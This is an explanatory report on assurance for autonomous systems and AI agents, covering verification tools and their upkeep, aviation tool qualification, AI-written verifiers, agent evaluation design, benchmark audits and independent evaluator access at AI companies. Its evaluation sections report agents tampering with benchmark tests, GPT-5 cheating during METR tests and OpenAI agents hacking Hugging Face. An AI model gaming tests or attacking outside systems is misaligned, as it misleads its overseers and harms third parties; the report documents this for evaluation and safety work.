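The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists about 25 tools. The most ambitious is the ALC Design Studio, for designing vehicles and other machines with learned components. Like the programme's other design studios, it lets an engineer train networks, generate test cases, run verifiers and assemble an assurance case in one place. Scenic is a language for describing scenarios, and VerifAI searches a simulator for runs of a scenario that break a stated requirement. Fremont and colleagues used both in their tests with a hesitating pedestrian.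 The list also includes neural network verifiers, run-time monitors and a tool for writing assurance cases. A few entries are only loosely related to assurance, such as a fast version of the game-playing algorithm AlphaZero.

The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal was still online in September 2026, and its front page still described it as open to the community. In June, the newest dated item on the site was a *Call for Papers* for a 2024 conference, followed by pages of placeholder Latin text.

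The site is a poor guide to the state of the tools, some of which are much better maintained. The table shows public records for three tools on DARPA's list (Scenic, VerifAI and NNV) and two others. The release dates come from PyPI, the main index of Python packages, and the number of maintainers comes from Socket's *verifai* page. Most of the other data comes from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects.

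| Tool | Purpose | Latest recorded activity | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic | Describes scenarios | Release on 7 May 2026 | – |
| VerifAI | Searches simulations for failures | Release on 8 May 2026 | Two package maintainers |
| NNV | Verifies neural networks | Entered VNN-COMP in July 2026 | 135 stars, 16 open issues |
| DNNV | Common front end for several verifiers | No change for over a year | 56 stars |
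| DNNF | Searches for counterexamples | Code change in August 2022 | 7 stars |

GitHub users star projects to bookmark them, so stars show interest more than use. A project's software requirements are often more informative. Ecosyste.ms' *Deep Neural Network Verification* page shows that DNNV needs Python 3.7, 3.8 or 3.9, and Python's developers stopped supporting 3.9, the newest of these, in October 2025.

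David Shriver hosts the code of both DNNV and DNNF. In 2026, without an institutional affiliation, he entered a new tool, Agate, in VNN-COMP. In a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, he says that Agate transforms problems similarly to DNNV. So the idea has outlasted the old code, but only because Shriver is still interested in it.

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that SV-COMP evaluated 61 verifiers for C and 11 for Java, and that only 43 of these had active support from a team. A tool with no team can still run if somebody has recorded how to install and call it. SV-COMP uses a community-maintained registry, the FM-Tools Marketplace, for these instructions. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes an add-on that lets AI agents use the registry to choose and run more than 60 verifiers without manual setup. The organisers need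 the registry every year, so a wrong entry soon causes trouble, whereas nobody depends on DARPA's portal in that way.

The ALC Design Studio is probably the hardest part of the programme to preserve, because an integrated environment works only while all its parts work together. Suppose it connects ten components, and each has an independent 90% chance of going a year without a change that breaks the connection. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Scenic and a verifier can each work without the studio. A future programme would do better to fund separate tools that share file formats.

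### From a written requirement to a monitor

NASA's Ames Research Center built its tools as separate programs that can pass results to one another. Brat's *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, presented at the project's close-out workshop, lists 16 tools, nine of them with a public link to the code. One of these, MESA, is marked "Not maintained", which could save newcomers time. Another tool, AdvoCATE, is open source but has no public link, two need a usage agreement, and the other four were unfinished, awaiting release or available on request.

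Every entry except MESA lists one technical contact. The same engineer is the contact for the monitoring tools Copilot and Ogma and for IKOS, which analyses C code. Brat lists Lockheed, GE, Bosch, CERN and Japan's space agency among the organisations that the requirements tool FRET has reached.

FRET turns restricted English into formal logic. Suppose the operator of the underwater vehicle asks it to "slow down promptly near obstacles". No program can check this, because "slow", "promptly" and "near" have no values. In FRET, the author has to write something closer to this, with distance in metres and speed in metres per second:

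whenever distance < 5 the vehicle shall within 2 seconds satisfy speed <= 0.3

The word "whenever" means that a new two-second deadline starts at every moment the obstacle is close. A wording that started only one deadline, when the obstacle first came within five metres, would allow the vehicle to slow down briefly and then speed up again beside the obstacle.

A monitor running on the vehicle doesn't have readings from two seconds in the future, so it uses past ones. With one reading per second, it raises an alarm if the distance was below 5 two seconds ago and the speed has been above 0.3 in all three readings from then to now.

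| Second | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1.0 | No |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.0 | No, but the deadline starts |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.7 | No |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.2 | No |

Ogma converts a formal requirement into a Copilot program, which treats each variable as a stream of readings. Copilot then generates C code for a vehicle's computer. The code has to store only the last few readings, so engineers know in advance how much memory it needs. R2U2, another NASA tool, can also monitor requirements from FRET.

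This monitor checks how the vehicle responds to the distance reading, not whether the reading is correct. If the sonar network misses the obstacle, the reading never falls below five metres and no alarm sounds.

### What the upkeep consists of

This monitor works only if FRET, Ogma, Copilot and a C compiler are compatible, and a new version of any of them can break it. Maintainers spend much of their time keeping up with changes in other people's software. Safety CLI's *Verifai* page lists a release of VerifAI that added support for Scenic 3. OCaml's *caisar* page records that CAISAR, a platform that connects neural networks to provers, moved to a newer version of the proof tool Why3. Kind 2, which checks models of control software, changed its proof format in version 3.0.0 to match a new one in the solver cvc5. Users whose programs read the old format then had to update them too.

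Bugs still need fixing after the grant ends. VerifAI 2.1.1 fixed an error that sometimes occurred when a Scenic program had more than ten objects. Users tend to notice an error like that, but a soundness bug, such as the average-pooling one in auto_LiRPA, can go unnoticed for years. When a soundness bug is fixed, people who relied on the false proofs also need to know. An open-source project usually has no list of its users, so a developer who puts a verifier's result in an assurance case should subscribe to the tool's bug reports.

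Documentation and releases take time too. The first CAISAR manual had worked examples on ACAS Xu, but they used an input language that nobody had fully documented. VerifAI's maintainers published version 2.1.0 on PyPI in June 2023 but left it off their own list of releases. Someone also has to answer users' questions, and little of this work leads to a paper.

### Open tools that need paid software

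A maintained tool with public code may still be unusable for someone who can't pay for the software it depends on. Ladner and colleagues list the outside licences that each VNN-COMP tool needs. Their summary table shows none for Vibecheck and Bright, but the developers mention Gurobi in their own entries, so the table here follows those entries.

| Outside software | Tools in VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|
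| Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program | α,β-CROWN (for certain benchmarks), Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright |
| MATLAB, a commercial computing environment | NNV, CORA |
| The tool itself is closed source | PyRAT (free for academic research) |
| Gurobi, optional | ACT, nnenum |
| None | n2v, SuperSimple, SobolBox, Agate |

The top seven tools are all in the first three rows. The best tool with no outside licence, n2v, came eighth and solved half of the regular instances, compared with 94% for the winner. The licences explain only part of that gap, since α,β-CROWN would still solve many problems without Gurobi.

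University researchers may hardly notice when an open verification tool depends on Gurobi, because the solver is free for academic use. A small company that wants to repeat their results has to buy a licence, and nobody outside the vendor can inspect the solver's code. The closed code matters for assurance because Marabou's false proofs probably came from its connection to an external optimisation program.

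The group behind NNV has started to remove the dependency by rewriting the tool in Python as n2v, which uses the open solver HiGHS. n2v solved 314 fewer instances than NNV in 2026, but anyone can install it. Another open verifier, alabsystems' *ny*, doesn't use any outside solver to reach a verdict, so its developers have to maintain a solver as well as a verifier. They still describe *ny* as research software.

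### Qualifying a tool for aviation

An aircraft maker that wants to use a verifier's results as certification evidence may also have to qualify the verifier. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody checks its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence required at five levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

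The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on how the tool could fail. A flight-code generator can put an error into the aircraft, so it needs TQL-1 for the most critical software. A verifier can only miss an error, so it normally needs TQL-5. If the aircraft maker also uses the verifier's proofs to justify skipping other checks, the level rises to TQL-4 for the most critical software. An engineer who uses the verifier only to look for extra bugs, and claims no certification credit for it, doesn't need to qualify it.

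Even at TQL-5, the aircraft maker has to state what the tool must do, test it against that statement in the setting where engineers will use it, and control the exact version. The qualification applies to one project, so the next project needs its own, although it can reuse some of the evidence.

Research tools rarely get this far, because their developers have seldom written such requirements and keep changing the code. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate version for reproducing its competition results and asks people to use the main version for anything else. An aircraft maker therefore can't simply cite the competition results as tests of the version it would install.

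Proof certificates may make qualification cheaper, because a project could in principle qualify only the small checker, not the large verifier. The regulator would have to agree, and the verifier would have to produce certificates, which most leading verifiers don't yet do in VNN-COMP. Developers could also share the cost of a common set of tool requirements and qualification tests. These would probably help aircraft makers more than another verifier would.

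### How two people built Vibecheck

The work needed to write a new verifier used to be a good reason to maintain an old one. AI coding has weakened that reason, and Vibecheck is the clearest example in this field. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded". *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) defines vibe coding as describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the result with little or no review.

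Vibecheck combines several known methods, including linear bounds and two kinds of geometric shape that enclose a network's possible outputs. It also has a fast branch-and-bound program for graphics cards, which its developers call "maybe new". It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, just behind α,β-CROWN, which builds on a library from 2020.

The conditions were unusually good for an AI agent. Bak had published an earlier verifier, nnenum, in 2021, and VNN-COMP lists him as one of its general chairs, so he knew what a competitive tool needed. The competition provided thousands of problems in a standard format and scripts to score the answers. Rival teams had published their methods and much of their code. With these resources, a developer can find out whether a change helps without reading the tool's code.

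Those conditions don't exist for most assurance software. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) describes asking an AI model to write and validate a program, whose demonstration then gave unexpected output. Agate, which nobody describes as AI-written, had a late bug that better tests might have prevented. Its developer has since written those tests.

AI coding agents should make routine maintenance cheaper too. An agent could probably adapt DNNV to a current version of Python quickly, but a maintainer would need good tests to check that the updated tool still gave the right verdicts.

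### Programs that come with a proof

A competition score cannot prove that a verifier has no bugs. Having a model prove its own code correct is a stronger approach. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as writing both a program and a machine-checkable proof from a formal specification.

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They collected tasks from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the manuals of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them between the three languages. After checks for quality and formatting, 10,868 tasks remained. Dafny and Verus send most of the proof work to automatic solvers, while Lean requires the model to construct more of the proof itself.

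A model receives a specification with gaps where the code and proof should go. Its answer has to pass a proof checker and a script that looks for cheating, such as a command that tells the checker to assume the result. If the answer fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

| Language | Best single model (2025) | Solved by at least one of nine models |
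|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

A user would have to run all nine models to get the higher figures, which are the better known. The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, on which the combined success rate was 42%. The combined rate was only 8% on CLEVER, a collection of 161 Lean tasks.

These rates are a baseline from September 2025, and models have improved much since then. The trend is clearest on DafnyBench, an easier test in which the program already exists and the model has to complete the proof. The best model solved 68% of it in June 2024 and 89% in 2025. Vaughan (2026) reports that AxDafny, a system that repairs its answers using the checker's feedback, reached 92.7% in June 2026. Because scores are now so close to 100%, DafnyBench can no longer measure how much better the newest models are.

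Work on larger programs is more informative. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how an AI agent wrote security software in SPARK, a language with its own proof tool, while a person supervised but wrote no code. In a blog post with the same title, Vaughan (2026) reports 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proved conditions. The supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand.

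Several critical defects escaped the proofs. Philipp also used official test cases with known answers, connected the software to independent programs such as OpenSSL, and measured whether its running time could leak secrets. Somebody had to build the timing test because no usable version existed. These tests can catch faults that a proof misses because the specification doesn't mention them.

### What stays scarce when code is cheap

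*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* points out that vibe-coded programs lack the kind of evidence that aviation, industrial and car safety standards require. *AfterVibe* (2026) proposes that people write specifications and leave the code to AI. On this view, a tool's code matters less than the specifications, test problems and expert review that show whether it works.

When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding answers, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of these answers, the proof was valid but the specification did not match what its author had intended. For example, one task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers. Its specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum. If a translation lost the second condition, a program that always returned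 0 would pass with a valid proof.

AI can also write specifications and tests. Models did most of the translation for the vericoding benchmark, and *AfterVibe* describes a system that extracts specifications from existing code, then tests them by having a model rebuild the code from them. Such a system is useful for old tools whose requirements nobody wrote down. But a specification extracted from faulty code may include the fault. One extracted only from NeuralSAT's 2023 parser, for example, would have required the same misreading of properties.

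Specifications are getting easier to write, but deciding whether they are right is not getting easier as quickly. For the underwater vehicle, somebody who knows the seabed has to decide whether five metres and two seconds are the right limits. Reviewers can save time by reading the specification instead of the code, as long as they trust the proof checker and separately test for anything the specification leaves out.

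If there is only enough money to maintain part of a verifier after a grant ends, the best parts to keep are probably its test problems with known answers, its written requirements and a record of past bugs. A later team could use these to rewrite the program with an AI agent and check whether the new version repeats the old one's bugs.

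## Shared evaluations for software agents

A software agent is an AI model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. An agent that edits a company's code or handles its refunds acts without direct human control, so the company needs evidence of how the agent behaves in use, as it would for an autonomous vehicle or robot.

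Some of that evidence is easier to collect for agents. An agent can run the same programs on a test computer as it would in real use, and testers can run a thousand copies at once. But the conditions are much less stable. Water resists a hull the same way every year, while a website can change overnight and physics doesn't limit what customers ask for. Developers release new models every few months and often change the instructions and tools around a model in between. They also do most of the testing, because they have the unreleased models, the computing power and the records of use.

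### The parts of an agent evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, publishes an open-source framework called Inspect for writing and running evaluations. An evaluation of a refund agent at an online shop might look like this, slightly shortened:

```
Task(
    dataset=[Sample(
        input="Please cancel order 1042 and refund me.",
        target="order unchanged")],
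    solver=react(tools=[read_orders(), issue_refund(), send_reply()]),
    scorer=compare_database(),
    sandbox="docker",
    message_limit=30,
)
```

The task consists of the customer's request and the correct outcome. Order 1042 has already left the warehouse and the shop doesn't refund shipped orders, so the agent should leave the order unchanged and explain why.

The environment is a sealed-off container with a copy of the shop's database, so a mistake can't affect a real customer. Inspect supplies `react`, the loop that passes messages between the model and its tools. The evaluation's author writes the tools, which determine which failures the test can reveal. Without `issue_refund`, for example, the agent couldn't make a wrongful refund. A low message limit can make a capable agent look incapable.

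The scorer decides whether a run succeeded. It can be an ordinary program, a person or another AI model. Inspect saves a log of the settings, messages, tool calls and scores, so others can find out why a run passed or failed.

### A scorer that rewards doing nothing

The scorer in this example compares the database with the expected one and ignores the reply. Suppose the author runs the task 100 times, then fixes the scorer so that it also requires an explanation to the customer. The numbers are invented.

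| What the agent did | Runs | Original scorer | Repaired scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained that the order had shipped | 60 | Pass | Pass |
| Crashed or sent an empty reply | 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Issued the refund | 10 | Fail | Fail |
| Success rate | | 90% | 60% |

Under the original scorer, a program that stopped immediately would score 100%. If 40% of the tasks in a larger benchmark required no change to the database, the same program would score 40% overall.

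A repaired scorer can also be too strict. If it requires the words "already shipped", it will fail an agent that writes "your parcel left our warehouse on Monday". Inspect can apply a new scorer to a saved log, so the author can correct mistakes like these without rerunning the agent if the log contains the information the new scorer needs.

### What audits have found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. They also found that an agent could tamper with the tests in SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, and score 100% without completing any job. They estimated that such faults can overstate or understate performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

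The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is used to check whether an agent can solve a task only if it has the skill the task is meant to test, and whether a passing score means success. Benchmark authors should also report known faults under the checklist. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a test of computer security skills, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

Faulty tests can also reject good work. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the original solutions in training. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a test that unfairly rejects other solutions, so a score near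 100% may partly reflect memorization.

A code change can pass a benchmark's tests fairly and still not be good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, audited its own tasks and removed 15 of the 170 and changed another 53, together 40% of the set, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error, or an easy way for an agent to score well without doing the work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning OpenAI's GPT-5 produced during tests, which uncovered many cases of cheating that the final scores would not have revealed.

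The framework can change the score as well. METR ran the same tasks in Inspect and in its own older framework, Vivaria, and estimated the length of task that each model had a 50% chance of completing. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, and those for OpenAI's o3 were 94 and 78. Sonnet's lead over o3 was 30% in Vivaria and 110% in Inspect. Much of this difference may be noise, but o3 and one other model did significantly better in Vivaria when METR compared the results task by task. Evaluators should therefore report the framework and instructions along with the model.

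### How quickly the tasks run out

The length of task that a model completes half the time is its time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR tries each model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. In a simple version of such a curve, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

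P = h / (h + t)

which is 50% when t equals h, and falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In January 2026 METR published a larger task set with 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on it, with a 95% range of 2.8 to 12.2 hours. The range was wide partly because the set had few tasks that were too hard for the newest models. By February, METR (2026) considered the enlarged set nearly saturated.

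METR then had to write harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

This means that keeping a benchmark useful takes a lot of work. Suppose an organisation has tasks of up to eight hours and adds 100 that take 32 hours each. The maximum task length doubles twice, so at the current rate the new tasks extend the benchmark's life by about seven months. If three people attempt each task to establish how long it takes, the attempts require 9,600 hours in total, or more than five working years. Extending the benchmark again, to 128-hour tasks, takes four times as many hours and adds about another seven months. METR has already had to limit this work. In January, it had measured human times for only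 five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make them 2.3 times too high or too low. The trend is therefore better evidence than any one model's estimated horizon.

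The trend also mainly describes tasks that a program can score. METR's November work included some tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Tasks like these may stay informative for longer, but an expert has to score every answer, and experts may disagree.

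### Sharing tests, logs and incidents

Open task suites are the simplest thing to share. Anyone can run them, and outsiders found many of the faults described above by reading the code. But the tasks and solutions can end up in training data, and the suites may be too easy within a year. They are most useful for checking whether an update has broken something that used to work.

Hidden tests stay useful longer than public ones, but closed AI models make them hard to keep hidden. A competition organiser can run a verifier on a rented machine without showing the problems to the verifier's developer. A closed model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the evaluator has to send the hidden tasks there. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them, but the evaluator has few ways to check.

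A common log format lets a second laboratory check a result without paying to run the agent again. The laboratory can search the logs for cheating, crashes and faulty scoring, or apply its own scorer. But publishing every log would reveal the tasks, and logs from real use may contain passwords and customers' messages. A reasonable compromise would be to publish logs from retired tasks and give auditors access to the others.

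Tests still cover only the situations that someone thought to include. The AI Incident Database, an open collection run by a nonprofit, gathers reports of harm from AI in use, mostly from the press. Evaluators can use these reports to decide what to test next, but the collection misses incidents that journalists don't hear about, and press reports rarely include the agent's log. METR has had better material for its investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

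Incident databases for AI, like the federal records on driverless cars, lack data on exposure, meaning how much the systems were used. The number of tasks an agent runs should be easier to obtain than a fleet's mileage, because the company that hosts the agent can count them all. Companies would need to agree on what counts as one task, since an agent may answer a question in seconds or work on a program for days.

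### Evaluators inside AI companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Outsiders can examine that monitoring and those procedures only with the company's help.

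In October 2026, two AI companies were at different stages of giving independent evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require certain redactions.

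OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with an agreed subject. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Host | Evaluator | Subject | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require some redactions |
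| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Initially covers one training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
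| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The reinforcement learning mentioned in METR's row is training by trial and reward. The details of Apollo's, METR's and Goodfire's work at OpenAI come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the programme but considers it well short of Altman's promise. Transluce also states, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

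Transluce's publication limit seems to matter most for safety. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise during that time. If Transluce finds a serious problem only in an unreleased model, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it cannot tell the public.

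A company that can't block a report can still redact most of the evidence in it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing speed-up. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full report, so she estimated from public figures that Anthropic's researchers must be working perhaps ten times faster, with a wide margin either way.

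METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore treat the redacted parts as an informed opinion from people who saw the data, but they can't check the reasoning. Apollo and Transluce have secured similar rights to explain how restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard form from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator used it, readers could compare how much access evaluators had for each report.

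### What an assurance case can use

To claim that its agent makes a wrongful refund in fewer than one in 1,000 requests, the shop would need about 3,000 independent runs without one, by the rule of three. If each run takes five minutes, 100 copies of the agent running at once could finish in two and a half hours. The shop could repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or tools change, which a vehicle maker could not do with road tests.

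Repeated runs of the same request may not be independent, because an agent that fails on an unusual kind of request might fail on it every time. If the shop has 50 test requests and runs each one 60 times, it gets 3,000 runs but has tried only 50 situations. In the worst case, the useful sample size is 50 and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%, not 0.1%. The shop needs thousands of different requests, preferably drawn from its real mail.

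Even those support a claim only about ordinary customers. If one customer finds a message that gets a wrongful refund, others can copy it, and the failure rate will rise although the agent hasn't changed. The shop should test and report deliberate attempts separately, because it can't measure now what share of next month's requests will be dishonest.

A published time horizon is little help with this claim. On the simple curve given earlier, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at least 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. The curve for a real model may be steeper or flatter, and the measure doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from a damaging one.

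Developers sometimes need capability tests to argue that a model is too weak to do something dangerous. METR (2026) reviewed such an argument by Anthropic, about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate AI research with catastrophic results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence behind its opinion, including five passages redacted from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review resembles an independent assessor's examination of an assurance case for a machine.

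The two kinds of argument are vulnerable to opposite scorer errors. A lenient scorer makes the refund agent look more reliable than it is, while one that rejects working solutions makes a dangerous model look weaker than it is. Rushed testing also makes a model look weaker. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected o3 and o4-mini to score higher with more effort from the testers. A developer claiming that a model is weak should therefore show that the testers tried hard to make it succeed. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to answer an assurance checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading.

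An argument that an agent is safe because it is too weak to cause harm also goes out of date quickly when the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months. A more durable option is for the shop's payment system to block any refund on a shipped order unless a person approves it. That rule takes a few lines of ordinary software, and engineers can test it without knowing which model the agent uses.

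## Carrying assurance evidence from one sector to another

Engineers protect drones and nuclear inspection robots in much the same way, by putting a simple safeguard around a component they can't fully check. A company that moves into a new sector might therefore hope to reuse some of its assurance work. How much carries over depends on what it wants to reuse.

### What has to stay the same

Algorithms and tools move most easily between sectors. A verifier works in any sector if it supports the network's file format and layer types. Monitoring tools can also move between sectors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes researchers using ROSMonitoring on both a robot arm for grasping space debris and a gantry robot that has to keep its distance from a person in a simulated warehouse. A new user still has to test the tool on the new software, and may have to qualify the tool again.

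Evidence about a component carries over to another sector only if the component, its inputs and the performance required of it all stay the same. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) report difficulty meeting these conditions even within the road sector. They tested a self-driving golf cart that used YOLO, a popular object detector. The test was indoors, with the cart's wheels on rollers and a printed picture of a car in front of it. The printed car had a lot of white space around it, and YOLO often labelled the whole panel a "bed", which had not happened in simulation.

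An argument pattern is a reusable outline of an assurance case, with blanks for the system, its operating conditions and the evidence. It transfers to another sector if the reasoning still holds with that sector's details in the blanks. Many arguments assume that the system can stop when something goes wrong. That is usually reasonable for a warehouse robot, but a drone in flight has to keep its rotors turning, and a spacecraft may have its gripper half closed on a tumbling object when a fault occurs.

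Failure rates from operating data transfer poorly between sectors. Suppose the underwater vehicle has run for 30,000 hours without a collision, which puts its collision rate below about one in 10,000 hours by the rule of three. A drone that flies ten times as fast covers the same distance in 3,000 hours, so even if it avoided obstacles equally well per kilometre, the record would support a bound of only about one in 1,000 hours. Descriptions of failures are more useful. If the underwater vehicle lost track of its position over featureless sand, a drone maker can test its drone over snow.

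A regulator's acceptance is the hardest thing to transfer, because it depends on the law as well as the evidence. Aviation regulators have long recognised much of each other's work, but they haven't yet agreed on machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance first, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is learning from individual applications. One of these is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Without an agreement, a manufacturer may have to certify the same system twice. If aviation regulators don't automatically accept each other's approvals, they are unlikely to accept one from a maritime regulator.

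### Filling in York's argument pattern

The Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, is a good test of how well an assurance argument transfers between sectors. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence to support them. The method covers components trained in advance on labelled examples, so it doesn't cover a network that keeps learning in service.

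AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside the component's development. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. The patterns are diagrams that connect each claim to narrower claims and eventually to evidence. In words, the top claim looks roughly like this:

[component] meets [safety requirements] in [operating conditions]

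Suppose the builder of the underwater vehicle wants to sell a drone that follows pipelines over land. The drone has a camera instead of sonar and flies at 10 metres per second instead of 1. The table uses invented numbers to show how the builder might fill in the six stages for each vehicle.

| AMLAS stage | Underwater vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Find the pipe and obstacles on the seabed | Find the pipe, trees and overhead cables |
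| Safety requirements | Detect an obstacle 20 cm wide from 5 metres | Detect a cable 1 cm thick from 26 metres |
| Data | Sonar images of different seabeds | Camera images in different light, weather and seasons |
| Training | Record of how engineers chose and trained the network | Same procedure, new record |
| Verification | Tests on unseen sonar images, and proofs | New tests and new proofs |
| Deployment | Checks on the vehicle's computer and on how the vehicle handles errors | Same kinds of check on a different computer and vehicle |

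The cable appears about a hundred times narrower from the drone than the underwater obstacle does from the vehicle. So the sonar network's test results would provide little evidence about the drone, even if the drone's camera produced images similar to the sonar's.

The builder keeps the list of questions, the templates, and staff who know how to use them. This saves some work, but less than the phrase "reusable argument" suggests. As *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. A hazard from another part of the drone, such as a battery fire, needs a separate argument.

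### A simple controller that takes over

The builder may have more success with the safety monitor. In run-time assurance, a complex controller that nobody has fully assured runs the vehicle most of the time. A simpler, trusted monitor watches it and hands control to a trusted recovery function if necessary.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, describes this arrangement for unmanned aircraft, and ASTM still lists it as the active edition. It has two limits. Crossing the outer one, called the predefined bounds, counts as a failure. The inner one is the trigger threshold, which determines when to switch:

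- If the system's output or behaviour exceeds the trigger threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function and the switch gives it control.
- The monitor may return control to the complex controller once that controller's behaviour is acceptable again.

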